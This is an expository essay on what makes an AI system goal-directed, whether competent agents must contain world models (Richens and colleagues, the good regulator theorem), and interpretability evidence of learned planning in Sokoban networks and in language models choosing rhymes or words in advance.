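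Habits provide some support for the argument. A driver who takes the usual route home without thinking still does so intentionally. However, the philosopher Markus Schlosser, whom Ashton and Franklin cite for this point, also holds that the person must have consciously formed a relevant intention at some time. The driver did this when first choosing the route, but a Q-learner never has.

They conclude, more cautiously than their title suggests, that a model-free agent may count as intentional only when we consider it together with its training environment. Without that environment, neither the agent nor anyone else can easily explain what its actions are for.

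### Whether talk of goals predicts behaviour

To take what Dennett calls the *intentional stance* is to treat a system as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will do what is rational given them. If this works better than other ways of predicting the system, Dennett thinks it has goals in the only sense that matters, and we should stop looking for a hidden fact that makes them real. For example, someone playing against a strong chess program can predict that it will win, even though they can't predict its moves.

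The obvious objection to the stance is that it can be made to fit anything. Any behaviour maximises some *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, because we can assign 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else. By that standard, even a stone has the goal of lying where it is. The usual reply is that a description in terms of goals is justified only if it is simpler or more accurate than a mechanical one. Laurent Orseau and colleagues tested this idea with a program that compares the two kinds of explanation for movements in a simple simulated world. It classed going round in circles as the behaviour of a device, and going straight to a particular area as the behaviour of an agent.

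In the maze, the hypothesis "it wants the most valuable food" perfectly predicts what both robots do until the food spoils. It then predicts that both will turn right, but the Q-learner doesn't. The stance can therefore distinguish between the robots if we test it in enough different situations. The stance would also fail for the Portia spider if an experimenter arranged the horizontal lines to lead away from the prey.

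Matt MacDermott and colleagues have turned this approach into a measure. As Rajcic and Søgaard report it, a decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing that the system is optimising that function. The prediction allows for mistakes, and its score is how far it improves on treating all the actions as equally likely. At a junction with two corridors, a robot that always turns towards the better food scores 1 bit, the amount of information in one toss of a fair coin. A robot that does so nine times in ten scores

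$$1 + 0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

and one that turns at random scores 0.

The result depends on the utility function we choose. After the news, the prediction fails for the frozen Q-learner if we use the food's new value, but still succeeds if we use the old one. We could say that the robot has stopped pursuing food, or that it is still pursuing food based on the old value, and the measure alone doesn't determine which description to use.

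### Systems that would adapt

Zachary Kenton and colleagues instead define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. This definition is based on cause and effect rather than on whether a system is heading for an outcome. Suppose someone swaps the far ends of the corridors in the two-room maze before the food spoils. A Q-learner that is still learning would eventually learn to turn right, so it is an agent by this definition.

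A robot controlled by a frozen Q-learner keeps turning left even after the corridors are swapped. If "the system" means only the robot as it is now, it isn't an agent. If the system includes the training that produced the robot, it is an agent, because a robot trained with the corridors swapped would have learned to turn right. Whether a thermostat is an agent also depends on what the system includes. Connected to a cooler instead of a heater, it will keep turning the cooler on in a cold room, but its designers would have wired it differently if they had known what it was going to control.

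So we can't tell whether the definition applies until we decide where the system begins and ends. That isn't necessarily a fault, because it separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether this robot will adjust if the world changes now, and whether it came from a process that would have adjusted. Butlin's theory concerns the second question, which matters for explaining why the robot behaves as it does. The first matters more to someone about to put a frozen robot into a new building.

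To decide whether a system is adaptive, we may have to look further back than its own training. The supervised copy learned from a fixed list of choices, which would have been the same if someone had swapped the corridors after the original robot was frozen. The copy counts as adaptive only if the system also includes the original robot's training.

### Is it in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such definition can make goal-directedness an objective measurement. In one of their technical examples, a mouse is in a maze without cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is as good as the best strategy. MacDermott's measure gives the mouse a 0, because a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. But in another example, a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, and whether the mouse "affects"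 that outcome depends on how we write down the problem.

Their more general objection is that the mouse's goal can be specified in many ways, all of which fit what it does in one maze. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not still want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. A second mouse adds to the difficulty, because if each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, the calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

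Looking inside a system may not show whether it is goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They trained another program to identify a network's task from its connection strengths, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, and researchers would do better to observe how agents behave in realistic simulations.

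The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Very different sets of connection strengths can do the same job, so it is hard to tell what task a network does from those strengths alone. The task might be much easier to identify from the network's activity. The networks were also classifiers, like AlexNet, so on Butlin's view they had no goals.

The argument about detail is better, because observations never single out one exact goal and a measure depends on the model behind it. But this doesn't leave everything to the observer. Once we specify the options and what each food is worth, anyone can check which way the robot turns on its first run after the news. We can also narrow down the mouse's goal by offering it other cheeses or feeding it beforehand, even if some finer distinction always remains.

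A further difficulty is that a system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore ask how much of its ability a model uses for a goal that someone has given it. Their measure is

$$\frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of random choices}}{\text{best result its abilities allow} - \text{result of random choices}}$$

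In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a ruler that gave slightly different readings each time. A separate test measured how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task. If random towers average 15 cm, the model measures well enough to average 17 cm, and its towers actually average 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75.

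Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most of them scored below 1 on some tasks. They often took too few measurements to find out which blocks were tallest. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores are now of limited interest, but the method is still useful because it separates effort from skill. However, it measures how fully a system pursues a goal it has been given, and assumes that the system can have one.

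### Does "goal-directed" just mean "model-based"?

Sutton and Barto's textbook connects model-based learning with what psychologists call goal-directed behaviour, and model-free learning with habit. In an online discussion among AI safety researchers, one asked whether the same distinction could define goal-directedness in general. For example, two programs could both play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by searching through the possible continuations before each move and the other by looking up its move in a table. They would play identically, but many people feel that only the first is trying to win.

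Another researcher replied that systems that use a world model to search for reward are typically goal-directed, but are not the only ones that are. Programs that learned to play complicated video games by model-free methods also seem to be trying to win. A simpler example is a robot that gets out of a maze by always keeping its right hand on the wall. This works in any maze whose walls are all connected, and it is hard to find a model in the robot. The replies also suggested that a planner that never updated its model would be less goal-directed than one that did, and that goal-directedness is a matter of degree.

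The first researcher answered that it might depend on where the right-hand rule came from, since a robot that discovered the rule could have inferred it from a model of mazes. Similarly, the video-game programs may have acquired a model during their model-free training, so we can't conclude from them that a system without a model can pursue complex goals. The wall-following robot is a better counterexample, but only for people who accept behaviour as the test. On Butlin's view, the robot has no goal if engineers wrote the rule.

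### Five systems compared

The table applies each account to a thermostat and four versions of the maze robot. The learner is a tabular Q-learner, and the frozen learner is the same robot after engineers stopped its training. The planner has a fixed map and a list of food values from its programmer. The supervised copy is a network that learned to imitate the frozen learner's choices. Some of the verdicts are inferences from the accounts, which do not cover all five cases.

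| Account | Thermostat | Learner in training | Frozen learner | Planner with a supplied model | Supervised copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel: plastic and persistent behaviour | yes, over a narrow range | increasingly | yes, in familiar places | yes, wherever its map is right | yes, like the original |
| Woodfield: states like desire and belief cause the action | only if its temperature setting is enough like a desire | no, its values do not record outcomes | no | yes, if its list and map are enough like desires and beliefs | no sign of any |
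| Dretske: learning connects an inner state to the output | no | increasingly | yes | no | yes |
| Butlin: learning is sensitive to instrumental value | no | increasingly | yes | no | no |
| Dennett: goal talk predicts better than the alternatives | hardly, its wiring predicts it as well | increasingly | yes, until the food changes | yes, also after its list changes | same as the frozen learner |
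| MacDermott: score for "seeks the most valuable food" (for the thermostat, "keeps the room warm") | high | rises with training | high until the food changes | high | same as the frozen learner |
| Kenton: would adapt, counting only the present system | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Kenton: would adapt, counting how it was made | yes, if its designers would have wired it differently | yes | yes | yes, if its programmer would have supplied a different map | only if the original's training counts too |

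## Why success at many goals requires a world model

The robot that keeps its right hand on the wall gets out of a maze without any obvious model of it. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that all intelligent behaviour could arise similarly, from machines that keep sensing and responding. He thought that AI researchers had invented neat models of the world, assumed that the senses would somehow supply them, and then worked on planning inside them. In his view, a robot could do without such a model because the world was its own best model, and the robot could look again whenever it needed to know something. Brooks did not mean that a robot should store nothing, but a later historical review, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his remark that critics often read the paper that way.

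The wall-following robot does only one thing, however. If its owner wanted to send it to the kitchen today and the charging point tomorrow, it would need to know more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any system that succeeds at enough different goals must have learned how its environment works, regardless of how it was trained.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

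The environment in the theorem is a Markov decision process without a reward. It has a finite number of situations and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can get from any situation to any other and always observes its current situation. The two-room maze qualifies if both rooms have a way back to the junction.

The agent receives a goal along with each task. The simplest goal is to be in a certain situation, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can form a sequence, such as going to the kitchen, turning on the dishwasher at the next step, and eventually returning to the charging point. If a sub-goal has to be met at the next step and isn't, the whole sequence fails. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, $n$. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in the example of a maintenance robot that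 must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer.

The *failure rate*, $\delta$ (delta), sets how far the agent may fall short of the best possible one. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest chance any policy could achieve. If the best policy would succeed 60% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. This standard places no conditions on the agent's internal workings.

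### What the first move reveals

Suppose that the robot's wheels slip at the junction, so a left turn takes it into the left corridor only 70% of the time and into the right corridor otherwise. We want to find out this probability by watching the robot's choices. Suppose also that it can make a high or a low beep, and that we give it a goal with two alternatives:

- beep high, then make ten left turns of which at most $k$ succeed
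- beep low, then make ten left turns of which more than $k$ succeed

The robot goes back to the junction after each turn. It can't influence how many turns succeed, so whether it meets its goal depends only on the beep. It must beep before the first turn, so it can't wait to see how the turns go. Brooks's advice to look at the world doesn't help, because looking at the junction now doesn't reveal how the next ten turns will go.

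| $k$ | Chance that at most $k$ turns succeed | Chance that more than $k$ succeed | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | low beep |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | low beep |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | high beep |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | high beep |

As we raise $k$ from 0, a faultless robot first beeps high at $k = 7$ out of ten turns, so we estimate that left turns succeed 70% of the time. The estimate is rough, because a robot whose turns succeeded with any probability from about 0.65 to 0.74 would switch at the same point. With 100 turns instead of ten, the robot would switch at $k = 70$, and the range would narrow to between 0.694 and 0.704.

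A less competent robot may choose the less likely alternative when the two are close in probability. If $\delta$ is 0.5, it can make either beep at $k = 6$ and $k = 7$, but it still has to beep low at 5 and high at 8, so it first beeps high at 6, 7 or 8, and our estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8.

Repeating this test for every combination of situation, action and result gives a complete transition model. Richens and colleagues turn the procedure into an algorithm whose only input is the agent's policy, so it doesn't use the agent's connection strengths or internal activity.

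### How accurate the model has to be

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for taking the action in the right situation and one for the result, and the first move uses another. Goals of depth $n$ therefore allow $(n-1)/2$ attempts. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

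The table shows this bound for a transition that happens half the time.

| Depth $n$ | Attempts | Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest possible error when $P = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Quadrupling the number of attempts halves the largest possible error. In the last row, the agent may do only a tenth as well as the best policy, but the probability can still be estimated from its choices to within 0.10. This is because, with 250 attempts, one alternative is nearly certain and the other nearly impossible unless $k$ is close to 125. An agent that chose the nearly impossible one would do less than a tenth as well as the best policy.

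The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If $P$ is 0.01 and the other numbers are those in the first row, the bound is 0.02, twice the probability. An agent can therefore treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible and still meet the standard. Success at longer goals requires a more detailed model.

### Testing the method on imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Each action in each situation had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

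| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped much more with the experienced agents. This may be because longer goals show more precisely what an agent has learned, but can't correct what it has learned wrongly.

Every agent failed some goals completely at every depth tested, so its worst failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. In this small environment, good average performance was still enough for the algorithm to recover the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the formula, with $n$ taken as the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04.

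The algorithm had no access to the agents' explicit models, so the experiment's result is evidence that the extraction method works. It does not show that model-free training produces a world model, because these agents were model-based.

### Goals one step away

A second theorem covers agents whose goals concern only the next step. Such an agent can be perfect without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. To get into the left corridor, the robot needs to know that turning left is its best chance, but not whether the turn works 51% or 99% of the time. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every action is then equally good, whatever the probabilities are, so a perfect agent can follow any policy.

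This is one difference from older results in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, which mostly concern single choices. Savage showed that if someone's preferences follow certain consistency rules, we can describe that person as maximising a utility function given some set of beliefs, which may be false. The main theorem of Richens and colleagues recovers the actual probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds.

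### Randomness and hidden situations

The original theorem assumes that the agent never randomises and always observes its situation. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

The guarantee covers agents that randomise only if their failure rate is below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to choose its beep achieves the either-or goal half the time whatever $k$ is, which is at least half as good as the best choice, so it can have a failure rate of 0.5 without knowing anything about the turn. The guarantee is also looser for agents that randomise, with the bound rising from 0.10 to about 0.18 when the depth is 51, $\delta$ is 0.04 and $P$ is 0.5.

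The result is stranger when situations are hidden. Suppose thick fog makes every place in the maze look the same. An agent that succeeds at these goals must still know how often left turns work. But after its first beep it can move at random, because there is no deadline and it will eventually make ten left turns at the junction by chance. It could achieve the goal without finding out. The theorem holds only if the goals refer to the real situations. If they refer to what the agent observes, an agent in the fog can perform perfectly without knowing the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if agents had to reach their goals quickly.

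These cases make the theorem less surprising. Each goal in the proof is in effect a bet on a single probability, and a system that bets well on every transition needs a good estimate of how likely each one is. The agent doesn't need to be good at finding its way. The theorem is therefore most relevant to systems whose tasks depend on comparing probabilities, as when the maintenance robot has to weigh a difficult repair against the chance of finding an engineer.

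However, an agent does not have to be good at many goals. The original theorem requires competence at every goal up to depth $n$, but its proof uses only a few of them. Those goals are complicated, because a goal such as "at most seven successes in ten turns" covers many different sequences of successes and slips. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences are enough. Suppose we ask the slipping robot for either one slip or a run of successful turns. The chance of a slip is 0.3, the chance of three successes in a row is $0.7^3$, or about 0.34, and the chance of four is about 0.24. A robot that always chooses the likelier option would choose three successes over one slip, but one slip over four successes. From those two choices alone, we can infer that the success rate is between 0.68 and 0.72.

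### Adapting to a changed environment

An agent may also have to pursue the same goal in a changed environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that can do this across a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what as well as how likely things are to occur together.

Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to learn what works there. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

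The proof again uses the point at which a choice changes. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug whenever a patient is more likely than not to have a disease, and 80% of patients normally have it. We tell the doctor that an earlier treatment has cured a random fraction $q$ of all patients, then ask whether to prescribe the drug to one of them. The probability of disease is $0.8(1-q)$, so a perfect doctor stops prescribing when $q$ reaches 0.375. Someone who saw only where the doctor stopped could calculate that the original rate was $0.5/(1-0.375) = 0.8$. From the doctor's decisions under enough hypothetical changes like this treatment, we can recover the causal links among all the factors that affect the result, including ones the doctor can't observe. If the decisions are only nearly optimal, we get an approximate model that may leave out weak links.

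Adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a robot can predict how likely each of its actions is to produce flames and smoke together. It can then plan for any goal involving flames or smoke without knowing which causes the other. But if someone installs a fan that removes the smoke, the robot has to know that the flames will still be there. Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that adapting to changed environments requires knowing the causal relations between things that change at the same moment, but succeeding at many goals doesn't.

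The 2024 theorem covers only single decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying a picture or judging a patient's risk, so it doesn't apply to a robot moving through a maze. Richens and Everitt expect that others can extend it to such cases. It also applies only to systems that perform well after changes to any of the relevant factors, and it fails in rare, finely balanced environments.

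### The good regulator theorem

People often cite a much older result for the same conclusion, from Conant and Ashby's *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970). A regulator is anything that controls a system, such as an airport's control tower or the part of a cow's brain that keeps its blood at a steady temperature. Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain that keeps its owner alive successfully and efficiently must model its surroundings.

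Conant and Ashby prove something more modest. They count a regulator as successful if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more predictable by shifting towards one response, so it isn't the best. If the two responses lead to the same outcome, it can drop one and become simpler. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has exactly one response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call it a model because its responses correspond to the system's states.

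By this standard, the greedy Q-learning robot's policy could be a model of the maze. So could a rule that gives the same response in every state, although neither needs to predict anything. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) explains that the best regulator without unnecessary randomness behaves as if it first worked out the state of the system and then chose a response. This doesn't mean it actually works out the state.

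The measure of success is also odd, because it rewards predictable outcomes even when they are bad. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a city whose streets fill with rubbish if nobody acts. Cleaning that works half the time leaves the outcome uncertain, whereas doing nothing guarantees dirty streets, so the regulator that does nothing counts as "good". Another commenter replies that "good" here only means good at keeping things regular, and that Conant and Ashby never claimed more. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't help those who use the theorem to show that competent agents understand the world.

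Wentworth's repaired version comes closer to the recent theorems because its regulator also needs a model to be ready for many tasks. The regulator has to store what it learns before later information determines which task it faces. If every difference in what it might have learned matters for some possible task, the best regulator must keep all of that information.

### A model that nobody consults

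The 2025 theorem shows that we can extract a model from the agent's policy, but Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. For example, a robot might choose its moves from an enormous table that lists the best first move for every goal. We could recover the transition probabilities from the table, even though the robot would only be looking up its moves.

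Like Ginsberg's universal plans, such a table would be far too large to build for long goals, so a system of practical size has to use structure that the goals share. Predicting with a single world model would be a natural way to do this, but the theorem doesn't rule out others. Researchers have to examine and alter a particular network's internal activity to find out what it does.

People use "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term covers video generators, simulators and predictors of what actions will do, and that even a policy can count as containing an implicit model. The theorem establishes only this implicit kind, whereas Brooks objected mainly to explicit models that designers build in.

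The theorem doesn't exclude model-free training, although Richens and colleagues' summary of their result, "no model-free path to general agents", could suggest that it does. The theorem implies that if such training ever produces an agent that meets the standard, the agent's policy will contain a world model, even though nobody designed one. Richens and colleagues argue that this removes a main reason for choosing model-free methods, which was to avoid the difficulty of learning a model. But designers may still find it easier to let training produce a model than to build and train one separately.

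The theorem also doesn't cover systems trained on a single reward. The Q-learner in the two-room maze doesn't receive a goal as an input, so we can't offer it different goals and watch where its choice changes. We can learn very little from its one choice. Suppose its left turns sometimes slip into the right corridor while its right turns always work, and both foods are still good. Turning left is then the better choice even if it works only one time in a hundred, because a slip takes the robot where a right turn would have taken it. A robot that always turns left could therefore have learned this in a maze where the turn nearly always works or in one where it hardly ever does. A large network trained on a single reward may still acquire a detailed world model, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

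## Planning found inside systems trained by trial and error

Researchers have to look inside a large network trained on a single reward to find out whether it has learned to plan. In the best-studied case, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, they could read the boxes' routes from a network's internal activity before it made the moves. Language models provide further evidence, most of it about whether a model chooses a word before it writes the words leading up to it.

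### Why a readable future is not enough

The usual tool is a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict something from a network's internal activity. Even if a probe can predict what the network will do several steps from now, that doesn't prove the network has a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The program does no planning, but the sequence is so regular that a probe could probably predict many of its later numbers. Probes can also pick up information that a network holds but never uses.

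The standard set by Bush and colleagues also requires researchers to change that information to see whether behaviour changes accordingly, and to look for signs that the network evaluates its plans.

### Reading routes from a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to solve.

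In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that learned the game without an explicit world model. It performed about as well as systems designed to plan, and in later tests it outperformed MuZero, one of the best known of those systems. It also did better with extra time to compute before moving. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that its success rate rises by 4.7% if it receives the first view of the board ten times. Guez and colleagues took such behaviour as a sign of planning, but a large stock of learned rules of thumb might also have produced it.

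Bush and colleagues trained a network of the same design on 250 million moves. It has three layers, and all of them run three times before each move. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues guessed that a network planning in this way would keep track of two things for each square:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto it
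- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it

In both cases the possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The right answer depends on what the network does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after it had finished each level.

Their probe has 32 weights, $w_k$, for each answer $k$. It multiplies them by the 32 numbers $g$ that the network stores for a square, adds up the results, and chooses the answer with the highest total:

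$$\text{score}_k = w_k \cdot g$$

A probe with only 160 weights is unlikely to solve the puzzle by itself. As a check, Bush and colleagues trained other probes on the board instead of the network's activity, and these did far worse. Most squares are "never" squares, so a probe could get most answers right by always choosing "never". To correct for this, they used a score that counts each type of answer equally.

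When the probe's answers are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow is missing. The routes grow over several rounds of computation. Some parts extend forward from a box and others backward from a target, often for several boxes at once. In one level, the network begins with an obvious route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one because the first is blocked. In another, it changes which box will go to which target. These revisions are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they are individual examples, and Bush and colleagues call this part of their evidence qualitative.

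Bush and colleagues also made the network stand still for the first five moves in each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over these rounds, the routes that the probes found came to match the network's later moves more closely. The network gained this ability early in training. The researchers saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million, and found that the more accurately they could read a copy's routes, the more extra levels it tended to solve when given extra time to compute.

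### Changing the plan

The next step was to put a different plan into the network. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Left alone, the network took the short path. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's memory of squares on the short path:

$$g \leftarrow g + w_{\text{never}}$$

At the start of the long path, the researchers added the weights for the direction leading onto it. In another 200 levels, they did the same with a short and a long route for a box. An attempt counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

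| Layer changed | Player takes long path, probe's weights | Same, random weights | Box takes long route, probe's weights | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked surprisingly often, and some sets worked much better than others, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the short route. But the probe's weights worked much better than random ones in every layer. The experimenters specified only the first step of the long route, and the network worked out the rest. If the arrows had been only a by-product of decisions made elsewhere in the network, changing them should not have sent it along a new route.

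### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in another DRC network. Its memory has 96 channels, each a map of the board with one number per square. In 59 channels, which they call *path channels*, a high number means a box or the player will move in a certain direction from that square. One channel might stand for "push right", for example.

The connections between these channels extend the routes. If a square has a high number in a "push right" channel, the connections raise the number for the square to its right, where the box will be after the push. They also extend routes backward from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe the connections as part of a learned transition model. Nobody designed this model, and the training rewarded only success at the game.

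Suppose a box is on the first square of an empty row and the target is on the fifth. The box needs four pushes to the right, from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The network starts by marking square 1, because the box is there, and square 4, because a push from there would reach the target. In the next round it extends the route forward to square 2 and back to square 3, and the two parts meet.

If a wall is then added on square 3, the network gives it a negative number, and the same connections carry this number back along the row, erasing the marks that led towards the wall. Another route, perhaps down and around the wall, can then replace the first. Connections that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn a corner, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight. If two routes conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

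To test the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information these channels had stored from earlier moves. The network's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did this to the other 37 channels. Erasing the stored information in 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the success rate by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. They also used their findings to improve the network, making its route-extending connections 1.4 times as strong. Although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, it then solved a 40-by-40 level.

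Searching from both ends is efficient when a problem allows it. In the maze with 30 two-way junctions, two searches of 15 steps that meet in the middle would have $2 \times 2^{15}$, or 65,536, sequences to check instead of more than a billion. Sokoban suits this method because the targets are visible, so the backward search can start from them.

### Search or rules of thumb?

A sceptic could say that this network only follows rules of thumb. Each connection does something simple, such as continuing a line or stopping at a wall, and no part of the network calculates the return of a complete plan.

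But any search program is made of simple steps, and the network's steps work together to predict where the boxes will go, reject blocked routes and choose the next move. Bush and colleagues give examples of the network forming plans on unfamiliar boards, including some with extra boxes and targets, some where walls appear and disappear, and some with no player. Memorised reactions would be unlikely to produce sensible routes in such cases.

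The sceptic has a better case about how the Sokoban network compares options. The planning robot compares predicted returns, whereas the network seems to choose between conflicting routes by how strongly it has marked them. Those strengths may track how good a route is, but a bias towards straight lines also affects them. The network does compare options before acting, but by a rougher method than the robot's.

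The system also has an advantage over a rat in a devaluation experiment, because the board shows the system everything it needs to know about its goals. These experiments don't test whether the system would change its route after learning elsewhere that a target had become worthless.

These results also don't show that model-free training generally produces planners. The DRC design is well suited to finding routes because it repeats its computation and lays out its memory like the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network that played Sokoban, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment. Erik Jenner and colleagues had already found in 2024 that a chess-playing network represents future moves and uses them to choose its next one. As Bush and colleagues note, that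 study didn't investigate a wider capacity to plan.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models write one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. Most of their training consists of predicting the next token in existing text, which is supervised learning rather than trial and error. Developers then usually train the model further, often by rewarding its own answers. Neither kind of training explicitly requires a model to choose a word in advance.

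Rhyme makes it possible to test whether language models plan ahead. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it wrote any of the second line, it had active *features* for both "rabbit" and "habit". Features are patterns of internal activity that researchers label by looking at the texts that activate them most. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The middle of the line changed along with the rhyme, since "like a" no longer fitted.

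The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan.

Hanna and Ameisen base their definition of *latent planning* on these two effects. In their sense, a model plans for a word if something inside it represents that word and has both of these effects:

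- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to write the word later on, after at least one other token.
- **Backward planning:** it causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

A model continuing the phrase "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and might fail to write "Austin" if someone removed that representation. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so there is no backward planning.

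Unlike Bush and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't require a model to predict and compare the outcomes of its options. A model can meet it by settling on "rabbit" at once and writing towards it, without predicting how the line would turn out with "habit". Claude 3.5 Haiku had both words active, which suggests that it had two candidates, but the experiments don't show that it compared the resulting lines. The rhyming results are therefore evidence that the model can aim for a word chosen in advance, but weaker evidence that it plans in Bush and colleagues' sense.

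### From "an" to "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in five models of the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). In the simplest task, a model had to continue a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and the model has to anticipate a word that begins with a vowel in order to write "an".

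All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but "a" is much more common than "an". The two smallest wrote "a" every time. The middle two did better as size increased, but only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The smaller models made these mistakes even though they could work out the answer. In a similar task about dogs leaving, they could work out that one dog was left but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

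To test whether the planned word mattered, Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned word in cases where a model had succeeded, and made them five times as strong in cases where it had failed. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it much more likely, even in the middle-sized models, which apparently had the beginnings of the same mechanism. Neither change had much effect on "a", which models tend to write by default.

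A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, through an association between the two words. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by holding all other features fixed, so that only direct effects remained. The effect became much smaller, which suggests that the planned word works partly through other features that represent "write *a*" or "write *an*". A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but this is less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the models also chose the verb to agree with a number that came after it.

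Couplets gave a weaker result. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features for a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which showed forward planning. To test for backward planning, they took lines that a model had written with and without this change, removed the last word from each, and had the model complete them while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme equally often for both sets of lines, so it had evidently not chosen the earlier words to lead up to the new rhyme.

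In these models, the rhyme seems to take effect late. Features that mark the approaching end of a line become active partway through the second line and direct the model back to the sound at the end of the first. The larger models sometimes prepared for a short phrase such as "in the night", but Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

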